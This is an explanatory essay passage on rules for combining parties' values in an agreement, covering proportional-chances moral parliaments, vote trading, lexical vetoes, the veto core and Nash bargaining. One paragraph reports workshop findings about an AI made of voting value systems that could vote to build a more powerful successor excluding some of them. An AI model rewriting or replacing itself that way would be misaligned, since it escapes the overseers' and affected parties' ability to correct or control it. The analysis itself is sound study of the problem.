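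Proportional chances voting adds that element of chance by, in effect, drawing one ballot at random. Amar (1984) proposed this for electing legislators, as a thought experiment. A candidate with 60% of the votes in a district would have a 60% chance of winning the seat. With hundreds of districts, the luck would mostly even out, and the legislature would resemble the voters. Luck can't even out in an agreement that makes a single choice. Newberry and Ord still prefer proportional chances for a moral parliament, because even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a minority that might win.

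### Deals under proportional chances

Without deals, proportional chances voting leads to the random dictator point, worth 50 to A, 30 to B and 20 to C. A and B can improve on this by both voting for the two-party plan. That plan then has an 80% chance of winning and C's plan has a 20% chance, so the result is worth 64 to A, 64 to B and 20 to C.

C's plan is worth nothing to A and B, so they would still like C's 20 votes to go elsewhere. C would gladly trade a 20% chance of its own plan for a good chance of the three-party plan. All three can therefore gain by voting for a lottery between the two-party and three-party plans. A and B won't accept less than 64, so the two-party plan must have a probability of at least 20%. C won't accept less than 20, so that probability can be at most about 71%. The deal leaves C with between 20 and 56, and A and B with between 64 and about 74.

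C's best result in this range is exactly the weighted Nash solution with gains measured from 0. This is a coincidence, but the Nash solution always lies within the range, because the argument that guarantees each party a minimum also applies to groups that pool their votes.

Somebody has to enforce these deals. If A votes for the two-party plan as promised and B secretly votes for its own plan, B gets 70 instead of 64 and A gets 40. If A cheats instead, A gets 74 and B gets 24. Without enforcement both have a reason to cheat, and they end up back at 50 and 30. The need for enforcement probably explains why experts disagree about the method. Newberry and Ord think it gives delegates a strong incentive to find good compromises, while Heitzig and colleagues think voters who face a random ballot have no incentive to vote for a compromise. Newberry and Ord's delegates make deals before voting,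 whereas Heitzig and colleagues are describing voters who fill in their ballots separately. A computer that runs the parliament can record promises and cast the votes accordingly, so Newberry and Ord's view seems right for simulated delegates.

The order of the deals also matters. Suppose B and C commit themselves to the three-party plan before talking to A. A can then keep voting for its own plan, which gives a result worth 80 to A, 30 to B and 35 to C. No outcome that leaves B and C at least as well off is worth more than 80 to A, so A has no reason to join them. B and C would do better to promise their votes only if A does the same.

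### Negotiating under a false belief

Under proportional chances, an option that almost everyone rejects can win. Newberry and Ord avoid this with a device that was already in Bostrom's sketch. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that proportional chances will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The false belief is supposed to preserve the incentive to compromise without the risk of an unlucky draw.

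If A and B knew the real rule, they wouldn't need C, since their 80 votes are enough to pass the two-party plan. C's only option would be to outbid B for A's support. A and C together could pass a lottery with a 60% chance of A's plan and a 40% chance of the three-party plan, worth 84 to A and 28 to C. But B could then offer A a 25% chance of A's plan and a 75% chance of the two-party plan, worth 85 to A and 60 to B. As the bidding continued, the result would get closer to A's plan.

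The table shows what the parties get from the same votes under the rule the delegates believe in and under the real one.

| How the delegates vote | If proportional chances decide (A, B, C) | If the most votes win (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Each party for its own plan | 50, 30, 20 | 100, 0, 0 |
| A and B for the two-party plan, C for its own | 64, 64, 20 | 80, 80, 0 |
| All 100 for one option, a lottery with a 20% chance of the two-party plan and an 80% chance of the three-party plan | 64, 64, 56 | 64, 64, 56 |
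| 20 for the two-party plan, 80 for the three-party plan | 64, 64, 56 | 60, 60, 70 |
| 71 for the two-party plan, 29 for the three-party plan | 74.2, 74.2, 20.3 | 80, 80, 0 |

The device protects C only if the delegates reach a deal that includes C and express it in the right form when they vote. They can put a lottery on the ballot as a single option or divide their votes between the two plans. Delegates who believe that each option's chance of winning is proportional to its votes see no difference between these methods. But when the option with the most votes wins, dividing the votes can raise C's result from an expected 56 to a certain 70, or lower it from about 20 to zero.

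The false belief can also lead a majority to split its vote and lose. Suppose 72 delegates like three nearly identical plans and give each 24 votes, while the other 28 vote for a plan that the 72 consider terrible. The 72 see almost no benefit in uniting behind one plan, because they think only the three plans' combined chance of winning matters. The terrible plan then wins with 28 votes. Participants in the LessWrong thread suggested approval voting as a remedy, or a series of eliminations, which would also require making the delegates forget each round before the next one begins.

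Capable delegates probably wouldn't stay deceived. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would eventually notice, but reply that one can stipulate that imaginary delegates are ignorant. Designers can't simply stipulate what a detailed model of a real party believes. The party signed the agreement and presumably read it, so the designers would have to remove that memory from the model, along with anything the party knew about moral parliaments. Even then, an intelligent delegate might guess that the designers wouldn't want to leave an important choice to chance.

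Even a suspicion that the most votes win would weaken C. Suppose every delegate gives this a probability *p*. A and B then expect 64 + 16*p* from voting together without C, so they demand more from any deal. The most C can get falls from 56 to 56(1 − *p*), and the least it would accept falls from 20 to 20(1 − *p*). If the delegates think the two rules equally likely, C gets between 10 and 28.

The deception also conflicts with the reason for simulating deliberators, whose conclusions are supposed to carry authority because they were well informed. The parties could avoid this conflict by having a well-informed deliberator work out what its party wants and a simple program then bargain for the party, calculating as if proportional chances would decide. The program wouldn't need to be deceived, but parties that use it have more or less gone back to a bargaining formula. One participant in the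 thread favoured fixed bargaining algorithms for a different reason, that very intelligent delegates might come up with unexpected strategies.

### Using the real lottery

The parties could instead tell the delegates the truth and hold the lottery. If all three reach a deal, the draw is between two compromises and little is lost. If the negotiations fail, there is a 20% chance of C's plan, which is worth nothing to parties with 80% of the weight. In return, C is guaranteed an expected value of at least 20, whatever the others do.

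Heitzig and colleagues recommend such methods only for decisions that a group makes often and that are not momentous. An agreement that makes one choice about everything is a single, momentous decision. They simulated almost three million group decisions and measured each voter's satisfaction on a scale from 0% for the voter's worst option to 100% for the favourite. Satisfaction averaged about 67% under plurality voting and 57% under a plain random ballot.

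Voting methods can reduce this loss without deceiving anyone. In *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010), each voter submits a consensus ballot and a fallback ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn fallback ballot decides. A, B and C all prefer the three-party plan to the random dictator point, so none of them gains by being the only one to refuse. But A and B could refuse together, name the two-party plan on their fallback ballots, and get 64 each instead of 60.

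MaxParC, a newer method by Heitzig and colleagues, makes support conditional. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and a rating of 30 means the voter approves the option if fewer than 30% of voters don't approve it. A program finds the largest set of approvals that satisfies these conditions. It then draws a ballot and picks, from the options approved on that ballot, the one with the most approvals overall. If A and C each rate the three-party plan at 1, they support it only as long as B does too. B can't exploit their support by withdrawing, because A's and C's votes would then return to their own plans.

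Average satisfaction under MaxParC was about 61%. Heitzig and colleagues prove that a compromise between all factions is stable under this method, even if some factions conspire, provided that two factions can't do better with a deal of their own. The three-party plan narrowly fails this condition, since A and B each get 60 from it but would get 64 from their own deal. If the options also included the lottery worth 64, 64 and 56, A and B would no longer gain by leaving C out.

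It might be hard to get A and B to agree to any of these methods. In an experiment with 616 participants, only 32% chose MaxParC over plurality voting when given the choice. The more often people's interests matched those of the majority, the more likely they were to choose plurality.

### Trading votes across motions

Delegates can express how strongly they feel only if they have something to trade. Greaves gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than not eating it, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. With only two options, the delegates have nothing to trade. Her version of the parliament, which measures gains from the random dictator point, therefore recommends a 90% chance of eating meat, however wrong the minority thinks it is.

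A second issue can change this. In another of Greaves's examples, a person gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and faces two choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reducing existential risk or to local people in need. The choice about killing is worth 19 points under common-sense morality and 1 under utilitarianism. The numbers are reversed for the donation. If a separate coin toss decided each issue, both theories would have an expected value of 0 on her scale. If each theory's delegates give up their votes on the issue they care less about, the person kills no one and donates to reducing existential risk, and both theories get 9.

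The delegates don't need a common scale for this, because each compares only its own priorities. They also can't gain influence by declaring everything vital, because a delegate who wants more say on one motion has to give up some say on another. For this reason, Newberry and Ord think the parliament resists fanaticism.

Newberry and Ord's main example depends on the parliament having several motions. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare, 30 also care about vertebrates, 10 care about all animals including clams, and 20 represent a rule against pork. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it. But the 40 delegates for human welfare like the curry least, and without a deal they would have a 40% chance of getting the pork pie. The 30 delegates for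 vertebrates prefer the clams to the curry. In a vote about one dinner, neither group has a reason to switch to the curry, so the prediction makes sense only if the other delegates can offer them something on another motion.

A participant in the LessWrong thread suggested that, if delegates can trade without limit and every vote adds the same amount of probability, each delegate should trade its votes on all other issues for votes on the one it cares about most. The result on each issue would then depend on how many delegates put that issue first. Delegates would also claim to feel strongly about everything, to get more in return for changing sides. Another participant replied that the designers could make all the delegates' utilities visible, which is possible for simulated delegates but not for human ones.

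Giving delegates a budget of votes across decisions doesn't replace negotiation. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained software agents to represent moral theories in simple simulated dilemmas. Each agent had the same budget for voting for or against actions, and the system multiplied its votes by the theory's credence. The agents couldn't make deals. They learned to vote tactically, putting all their votes on a favourite action even when they preferred it only slightly. As a result, raising the stakes for one theory might not increase its influence, and the best compromise could lose if it was no agent's favourite. Neither compromise plan in the example with A, B and C is any delegate's favourite, so both could lose in the same way.

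### Other rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament is also a general framework, because changing its procedure can reproduce other rules. If the largest delegation decides everything, the parliament follows the theory with the highest credence, which in the example chooses A's plan. If delegates approve only the options their theory permits and can't make deals, the parliament chooses the option most likely to be permissible. If each delegate honestly scores every option from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the highest total wins, the parliament applies the range-normalised weighted sum, which chooses the two-party plan.

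The weighted Nash solution fits the framework too, as a parliament that picks the option with the largest product of all 100 delegates' gains.

Restating a rule in this way doesn't make it equivalent to the others. In the LessWrong thread, one participant tested whether bargaining is equivalent to a normalised sum. Suppose X has 70% of the weight and Y has 30%. One of two equally likely motions will come up, and X and Y disagree about both. X cares twice as much about the first as about the second, and Y does the reverse. Because their preferences mirror each other, any normalisation that treats parties alike must give them the same scale. The weighted sum then lets X decide both motions. The unweighted Nash solution, with gains measured from the random dictator point, lets X decide the first but gives X only a 32.5% chance of winning the second.

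The framework's flexibility is also a weakness. If almost any rule counts as a parliament, recommending a parliament gives little guidance. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that political theory has no accepted model of the ideal parliament, and that fully specifying theirs may be roughly as hard as solving the problem of ideal government. They see this as a challenge but not a decisive objection.

Parties to an agreement have an easier task in one way, since they only need procedures they can all accept. But they still have to decide who writes the motions, how long the negotiation lasts, whether promises are binding and what happens in a tie. These details can matter as much as the seats. In the example, C can end up with anything from 0 to 70 with the same 20 delegates. Majority votes on a series of motions can also cycle, and most voting systems sometimes reward delegates who misrepresent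 their preferences.

The parties also have to decide how the parliament may change itself. Participants at two workshops in Boston studied this problem for an AI whose values are a collection of value systems that vote. If the AI can build a more powerful successor, the value systems included in the successor will vote for it, and those left out will vote against it. According to the LessWrong thread, the participants found no voting system that reliably prevents this. They considered an exception for votes about successors, but thought it would be hard to define without loopholes.

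A and B could do the same to C by proposing a new parliament without C's delegates. If the option with the most votes wins, their 80 votes are enough. Under proportional chances, the motion has an 80% chance of passing each time, and if A and B can keep proposing it, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is more than 99%. C's seats are safe only if the agreement protects them with a rule that no vote can change.

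## Vetoes that come before any weighing

A rule that no vote can change can protect outcomes as well as seats. A lexical veto does this by letting a party exclude an option before any weighing. (The word refers to the order of a dictionary, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same.) Vetoes come in several forms:

- Named outcomes: a party lists what it won't accept, for example every plan that leaves it with nothing.
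- A floor: every option must give each party at least a stated utility.
- A limited number of vetoes: each party can strike out some of the options, in proportion to its weight.
- Maximin: the option whose worst-off party does best wins. This has the same effect as raising a floor until any higher floor would leave nothing.

Some veto power is hard to avoid. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) studies rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions and never rank options in a circle. If there are more options than people, as in the example, any such rule lets at least one person veto a certain number of choices between two options.

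### Floors on plans and floors on lotteries

If every plan must give each party at least 20, only the three-party plan qualifies, and C gets 70 instead of the 0 it gets from the weighted sum. Any floor up to 60 has the same result. A floor of 65 rules out every plan, because the three-party plan gives A and B only 60.

C does much worse if the floor of 20 applies to expected utility and we then maximize the weighted sum. The result is a lottery with about a 71% chance of the two-party plan and a 29% chance of the three-party plan, which gives expected utilities of about (74.3, 74.3, 20). C gets only its floor because a higher chance of the three-party plan would lower the weighted sum.

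The two versions also protect C against different things. In the lottery, C still has a 71% chance of getting 0. That may be acceptable if 0 means an ordinary disappointment, but not if it means C's death.

A floor set as a number also depends on the scale. Suppose someone adds a sixth plan that is as far below the two-party plan for C as C's own plan is above it. On a new scale from 0 to 100, the two-party plan is worth 50 to C and passes a floor of 20. The parties can avoid this dependence by choosing a reference outcome, such as C's present situation, and excluding any plan C ranks below it. This requires only a ranking from C's deliberator.

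### Maximin

In the example, maximin selects the three-party plan, whose worst-off parties get 60. If lotteries count as options, maximin gives everyone about 62.2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same result because each party's greatest possible gain is 100.

Rethink Priorities describes maximin across rival moral views as a form of moral risk aversion, because it avoids anything that is terrible according to one of them. This makes it open to fanaticism. If one view holds that cutting down a tree is as bad as killing many people, maximin protects the tree, however implausible that view is.

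Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 100 removes the exaggerated stakes, but maximin still ignores weights. Suppose the fourth party from earlier sections joins, with 0.01% of the weight and a plan that only it values. Every plan now leaves somebody with 0, so all the plans tie under maximin. Breaking the tie by comparing the second-worst-off parties would restore the three-party plan.

### Preventing and steering in coherent extrapolated volition

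Yudkowsky's 2004 paper proposes a weaker form of veto. He wanted an AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few people strongly disagree, and he thought it should be easier to block such agreement than to create it. The AI would need less agreement to prevent a narrower set of futures, but more agreement to steer into a narrower set.

Yudkowsky's reason is that extrapolation becomes less trustworthy the further it moves from people as they are. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

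Excluding one of the five plans also restricts the choice less than insisting on one, since it leaves four plans available instead of one. This supports a lower standard for exclusion, but a party that can exclude any four plans can choose the fifth. The lower standard therefore needs a limit on how many plans each party can exclude.

Yudkowsky's rule weighs objections against support, so it isn't a lexical veto. He suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says, for example, that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, since hardly anyone else would gain much from it. C's case is less clear, because A and B each gain 20 points from the plan that C opposes.

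Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky withdrew these rules from the AI's starting design, keeping them only where they would not obstruct later improvements. He feared they would make the design too hard to replace. If changing a rule requires compromise, people may never be able to remove that requirement.

### Voting by veto

In 1978, the economist Dennis Mueller proposed a procedure that gives each person one veto. As de Almeida et al. (2019) describe it in *Sequential Voting by Veto*, each member of a group makes a proposal, and the status quo is added to the list. The members then take turns, in random order, striking out one option each. Since there is one more option than members, one option remains.

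With two people, the first to move can strike out the other's proposal. The second then chooses between the first person's proposal and the status quo, and accepts the proposal if it is even slightly better for them. Both write their proposals before they know who will go first, so each has a reason to offer the other something.

If nobody is indifferent between options, the winner is never anyone's last choice, but it may not be anyone's favourite. In an example with three voters and four options, each voter strikes out a different option and the fourth wins, although each of the other three would beat it two to one in a head-to-head vote. One voter can also block an option that everyone else ranks first.

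The procedure would not protect C, even though it ignores weights, which should help the smallest party. Suppose A and B proposed two versions of the two-party plan and C proposed the three-party plan. C could strike out only one of the two versions, and A and B would strike out the three-party plan and the status quo, leaving C with 0. The guarantee about last choices doesn't help C when three of the four options are worth nothing to it.

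### Vetoes in proportion to weight

The economist Hervé Moulin extended the idea to groups in 1981. The number of options a group can veto is the largest whole number below its share of the votes times the total number of options. A group blocks an option if there is a set of options that all its members prefer to it, and the group has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set. The options that no group blocks form the proportional veto core.

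*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example in which sixty people rank three options as *a*, *b*, *c*, and forty rank them as *b*, *c*, *a*. The forty are 0.4 of the voters, and three options times 0.4 is 1.2, so they have one veto and block *a*. The sixty also have one veto and block *c*, so only *b* remains. A majority vote would have chosen *a*. A minority with a third of the votes or less would have had no veto.

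Under this threshold, C has no veto, because five plans times its 20% weight is exactly 1. A can block B's plan and C's plan, and B can block one plan, but neither will veto the two-party plan. If the weighted sum is then used to choose among the remaining plans, C gets 0.

With slightly more than 20% of the weight, C would have one veto. It values three plans at 0, and it could block the two-party plan by ranking it last among them. The weighted sum would then select the three-party plan. Adding a sixth plan to the list, even a trivial variant of C's own plan, would have the same effect, because six times 20% is 1.2, which is more than 1.

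Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, address this dependence on the list by giving each option a share of the total and letting a group veto options up to a certain combined share. Suppose a language model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. If each statement's share is the probability that the model produces it, even a small minority can block the insults. But the parties must agree on the shares. C could block the two-party plan only if that plan and its variants together had a share of less than 20%.

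When there are infinitely many options, the core can be empty. For example, if the options are numbered without end and everyone always prefers a higher number, the whole group blocks every option. Chooi and colleagues show that slightly reducing each group's veto power guarantees that at least one option remains unblocked.

Giving groups more vetoes can cause deadlock even with three options. Under Moulin's rule, a group can block an option only if its members all prefer the same other options to it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger version in which members need only prefer the same number of options, which can differ between members. Suppose one voter ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. The first blocks *c*, the second blocks *a*, and together they block *b* because each prefers a different option to it,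 so no option survives. Moulin proved that a proportional share is the most veto power that groups of each size can have if some option must always survive.

The core usually contains several options. Ianovski and Kondratev show that if there are many voters with random preferences, it contains half the options on average. To choose one, they propose that voters use up the options at a steady rate, starting from the bottom of their rankings, and the last option left wins. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) allows different weights for both voters and options. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), people have applied the core to choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

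An option that hardly anyone wants can survive if its opponents don't agree on enough better options. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, tested a version in which voters can block only options they disapprove of. In nine surveys about real elections, about 4% of voters typically approved of the least popular surviving option.

Their alternative compares the size of a blocking group with the number of people who approve the option, instead of with all voters. A small group's power hardly changes, but an option needs approval from at least half the voters to survive. In the example, this lets C veto the two-party plan if C ranks it last. Parties with 80% of the weight approve the plan, and C's 20% is a quarter of that, so C can block up to a quarter of the options, which is enough to block one plan out of five.

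### What vetoes cost

If every party has an unlimited veto and disagreement is worth 0 to everyone, weights no longer matter, and a party with 0.01% of the weight would have as much power as A. C could refuse everything except a lottery with a 90% chance of its own plan and a 10% chance of the three-party plan. A and B would get 6 each, which is more than the 0 they would get from disagreement. But A and B can make similar demands, so the parties may never agree, and if they do, the result depends on who holds out longest.

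Simulated deliberators might not hold out as a tactic, but one could sincerely find every plan except its own unacceptable. The rule would treat its objections the same way as overstated ones.

Vetoes also ignore how much the other parties lose. Suppose the three-party plan were worth only 21 to A, 21 to B and 20 to C. A floor of 20 would still select it over the two-party plan, so A and B would lose 59 points each to give C 20. If the plan were worth 19 to C, it would fail the same floor, so a floor is as abrupt as the weighted sum.

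### Outcomes that a party can't accept

The case for vetoes is strongest when an outcome is irreversible or abhorrent to a party. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that the right choice between *a* and *b* in their example depends on what the group is deciding. The majority's favourite may be the better president, since the other candidate would face constant opposition from 60% of the public. But if the group is choosing a settlement to an armed conflict, one that 40% of people rank last is unlikely to end the violence.

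Vetoes can also prevent extortion. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with an objection to bargaining from the random dictator point. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Without a deal, the others face a 1% chance of −100 and a 99% chance of at most 1, worth at most −0.01 on average. They would do better to give the 1% control of all resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell. If the agreement excluded hell before the draw, the 1% could not make this threat.

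But that protection fails if the 1% also have an unlimited veto, because they could block every good future until the others gave in. Banning particular outcomes is therefore much safer than granting a general veto.

Irreversibility is a reason for caution only if a veto keeps other options open. If an agreement makes a single choice about everything, a vetoed plan may be lost forever, and the party that vetoed it could be mistaken. Delay can also be irreversible, for instance if people die while the parties wait for a plan that everyone accepts.

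### Ways to limit vetoes

The parties can fix a list of forbidden outcomes when they sign. Nobody can then extend the list to gain leverage, but the list relies on the parties' present judgment, which the deliberation was supposed to improve. Yudkowsky refused to put a bill of rights into his starting design for this reason. He guessed that at least three out of ten rights he wrote would be mistakes, and hoped that a wiser successor would write the bill instead. He was more willing to consider a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the final result and can stop it but can't change it.

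A compromise would let the simulated deliberators remove prohibitions from the list but not add any. This would correct needless prohibitions, but it wouldn't help a party that failed to foresee something terrible.

Proportional quotas stop a tiny party from blocking everything, but C's lack of a veto shows that they depend heavily on exact weights and the length of the list. The agreement could instead require objections from two parties to veto a plan. With a floor of 20, two parties would object to each party's own plan, but only C would object to the two-party plan, so it would survive and the weighted sum would select it. This rule stops a single party from holding out, but it also leaves a party unprotected when no other party shares its objection.

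Under another limit, from Dong and colleagues, voters can't help block an option they approve of. If C's deliberator approves the three-party plan, C can't veto it to get better terms. This works only if the agreement takes approvals from the deliberators rather than from what C says it would accept.

Finally, the agreement needs a default in case the vetoes eliminate every option. Arbital recommends that an AI leave alone the matters on which people's extrapolated wishes don't agree, such as pizza toppings. For a single choice about everything, however, leaving things alone means accepting the disagreement outcome. In the example, a floor of 65 would therefore leave every party with 0.

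Lowering the floor until a plan passes would select the three-party plan. Another option is a headcount rule, which Rethink Priorities describes as ranking options by how many moral views rate them above some threshold. A version that counted weights would select the two-party plan, because that plan gives at least 65 to parties with 80% of the weight, while the three-party plan gives that much only to C. With this rule as the default, C would get 70 if the floor were 60 and nothing if it were 65.

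## One decision about everything or many separate ones

A, B and C have only one choice to make, but most agreements would have to settle many questions over many years. The parties could apply their rule once, to a plan covering every question, or separately to each question as it comes up, and under most rules the two methods give different results.

Sometimes planning ahead only removes luck. Suppose A, B and C faced the same five plans in each of ten years, and their utilities added up over time. If they used weighted Nash separately each year, they would hold ten lotteries, each with a 20% chance of the two-party plan. If they planned all ten years together, they could use the two-party plan in two years and the three-party plan in eight. Their average utilities would still be 64, 64 and 56, but now for certain.

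### Two choices, apart and together

The difference is larger when the questions matter more to some parties than to others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the choices that illustrated vote trading: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend money on reducing extinction risk or on helping homeless people. The person deciding gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell lists the value under utilitarianism, then the value under common-sense morality.

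| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Applying the Nash solution to each question separately gives a coin toss for each, because with only two options the result doesn't depend on how much each theory has at stake. Each cell then has a one-in-four chance, and the expected value is 0 under both theories.

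The Nash solution picks (9, 9) if the four cells are options in a single decision. That outcome is 19 above each theory's worst value of −10, so the product of the gains is 361. The two coin tosses give each theory a gain of 10, for a product of 100.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash solution. Nobody can model every decision at once, and there is no privileged way to divide the world into smaller decision problems, so they want a rule to give the same answer under many different divisions. They call this condition small-world consistency.

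A weighted sum meets this condition if it uses one fixed scale and the questions are separable, meaning that the value of each answer doesn't depend on the other answer. In this example, letting two people die lowers utilitarianism's score by 1 point and raises common-sense morality's by 19, wherever the money goes. The total for a combination is the sum of its parts, so choosing the best answer to each question also produces the best combination. Here (9, 9) has the highest weighted sum whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 5% and 95%.

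This advantage disappears if each question gets its own scale. Range normalisation would then treat 1 point and 19 points as equally important. With 60% credence, utilitarianism would win both questions, and the result would be (10, −10).

The questions also may not be separable. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* imagined a parliament that votes on whether cows are people and then on whether to ban eating people. A delegate who opposes cannibalism but wants to eat beef may support the ban only if the parliament has decided that cows aren't people. Even a weighted sum can't score the ban correctly without the result of the other vote.

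### Settling questions without closing them

Parties can sometimes settle issues one at a time and still reach the outcome they would have reached by deciding them all together. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* (Ponsati and Watson, 1997) studies two parties who settle issues in sequence but put nothing into effect until they have settled them all. A rule has agenda independence if bargaining this way produces the same outcome as bargaining over everything at once. Ponsati and Watson prove that only the Nash solution combines this property with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a monotonicity condition for individual issues.

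This is consistent with the previous example because the rule there settled the first question without taking the second into account. Suppose we instead apply the rule to the killing first, take the later decision about the money into account, and measure gains from the worst combined outcome. If two people die, the best available deal about the money is (9, 9), with a product of 361. If one person is killed, the best remaining lottery has a product of about 5. The rule therefore selects letting two people die and then reducing extinction risk.

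The method works only if the parties can foresee the later questions and postpone action on the earlier ones. Ponsati and Watson compare two more procedures. Among efficient and symmetric rules, only the sum with equal weights gives the same result under all four procedures. This is a strong argument for sums, at least for parties who can agree on a scale.

### Votes that go round in circles

Voting on questions separately can produce a cycle. Newberry and Ord give an example with three theories that have equal credence. One ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z*; another ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*; and the last *y*, *z*, *x*. Two thirds of the delegates prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *z* to *x*.

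A cycle can leave everyone worse off. Suppose each theory values the three options at 10, 5 and 0, and each theory loses 1 point whenever the option changes. Starting from *y*, a majority would vote to move to *x*, then to *z*, and then back to *y*. Two of the theories gain a net 4 points from each move, but after all three votes every theory has lost 3 points.

The example with A, B and C narrowly avoids a cycle because the vote between the three-party plan and A's plan is a tie. If A had 49% of the weight and B had 31%, A's plan would beat the two-party plan by 49 to 31, because C is indifferent. The two-party plan would beat the three-party plan by 80 to 20, and the three-party plan would beat A's plan by 51 to 49.

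Separate votes can also harm everyone even when there is no cycle. Suppose any two parties can outvote the third, and three proposals come up one after another. Each proposal gives two parties 10 points and takes 30 from the third, and a different party loses each time. All three proposals pass, and every party ends up 10 points worse off than if they had all failed. Newberry and Ord point out that delegates can't make trades across decisions that the parliament treats separately.

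They think a rule that avoids fanaticism can hardly avoid circular preferences. The philosopher Nick Beckstead showed that, under ordinary uncertainty, every approach has one of three faults. Either it is reckless, so that tiny chances of enormous payoffs control the decision, or it is timid and rejects a slightly lower chance of success however much larger the payoff, or its preferences are inconsistent between choices.

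### Why nobody can decide everything at once

A single decision about everything avoids the problems that a sequence of votes can cause, but the parties can't work it out in practice. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and each further question doubles that number. The parties would also have to foresee every question. Newberry and Ord conclude that such a decision might be unimpeachable in theory but give little or no practical guidance.

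As a compromise, participants in the LessWrong thread suggested that delegates could agree on how to answer every possible question before they know which ones will come up. If the question about killing and the question about money were equally likely to arise, the delegates for both theories would gain by agreeing to let two people die in the first case and to reduce extinction risk in the second. But the delegates need to agree on how likely each question is, and a delegate who gives way on the only question that arises gets nothing in return.

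Another participant suggested adding dummy motions that nobody would carry out, so that delegates facing a single decision still have something to trade. The participant admitted this was ugly. It also depends on deceiving the delegates, as does the hidden plurality vote in Bostrom's parliament.

### One merged goal or a rule that runs again

The parties could bargain once over the plans they know about, turn the result into a single utility function, and let a computer maximise that function from then on. This works because an efficient compromise maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If a committee always made efficient choices, an observer could estimate the weights from its behaviour. But real committees rarely reach an efficient compromise, so the observer would first have to work out what the members would agree to after reflection, which is what the simulated deliberation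 was for.

A merged function also doesn't reproduce the original bargain when new options appear. In the example, the weighted Nash result corresponds to a weighted sum with C's utilities stretched by one seventh. On this scale, the two-party and three-party plans tie at 64, so the function doesn't determine the probabilities in the lottery between them. The table shows the effect of adding a sixth plan.

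| Sixth plan (A, B, C) | Merged function fixed at the start | Weighted Nash run again |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any lottery between the two compromises | 64, 64, 56 |
| 90, 90, 0 | 90, 90, 0 | 72, 72, 42 |
| 55, 55, 95 | 55, 55, 95 | 64, 64, 60.8 |

The merged function is still efficient, but it switches entirely to the new plan in both cases. C loses everything in one case and gets 95 in the other. By fixing the function, the parties agree on an exchange rate between their utilities before they know what they will have to trade.

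Another option is to run the rule again with the last agreement as the new disagreement point. If the plan worth (90, 90, 0) appeared after the parties had agreed on (64, 64, 56), weighted Nash would give them about 65.6, 65.6 and 56.9. Nobody loses, but the result now depends on the order in which plans appear. A and B would have had 72 each if the new plan had been on the list from the start.

*Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) discusses rules that avoid this dependence. These rules raise the parties' utilities from the disagreement point in a fixed ratio until no feasible option allows more. If the parties' gains must be equal on the 0-to-100 scale, each party gets 62.2 from the original five plans and 63 after the plan worth (90, 90, 0) appears. They reach 63 whether they start again from 0 or continue from 62.2. Kalai showed in 1977 that proportional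 rules have this property, and that new options never leave anyone worse off under them.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same numbers here, but only because the new plan doesn't change anyone's best outcome. If a new plan were worth 200 to A and nothing to the others, Kalai-Smorodinsky would give A twice as much as B or C, and B and C would fall from 62.2 to about 47.5 each. A proportional rule keeps the ratio fixed, so B and C would lose nothing. But it requires the parties to agree on a common scale, which Kalai-Smorodinsky doesn't.

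Rachmilevitch adds a condition for parties who are waiting to learn whether more options will become available. They should be able to agree on a better fallback while they wait without changing the final result, whether or not the options are added. Under the equal-gains rule, A, B and C could guarantee each other 30 points in this way. Under weighted Nash, this guarantee would change the result for the original plans to about 63, 63 and 59, so A and B would have a reason to refuse it. Kalai-Smorodinsky fails the condition too. The parties could write a separate contract for each possible set of options, but such contracts can be complicated and give no protection if the talks collapse before the parties know which one applies.

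The choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky matters less if the options expand gradually. In *Bargaining with an agenda*, O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) model parties with equal weights who keep renegotiating as more becomes possible, each time starting from their last agreement. As the steps get smaller, both solutions lead to the same path of agreements, because the edge of the set of options is almost straight over a very short step, and both solutions divide gains along a straight edge in the same way. The path also depends only on how each party ranks the outcomes, so a party isn't penalised for disliking gambles. However, the model assumes that the options grow smoothly, so it doesn't cover the sudden change that a completely new plan brings.

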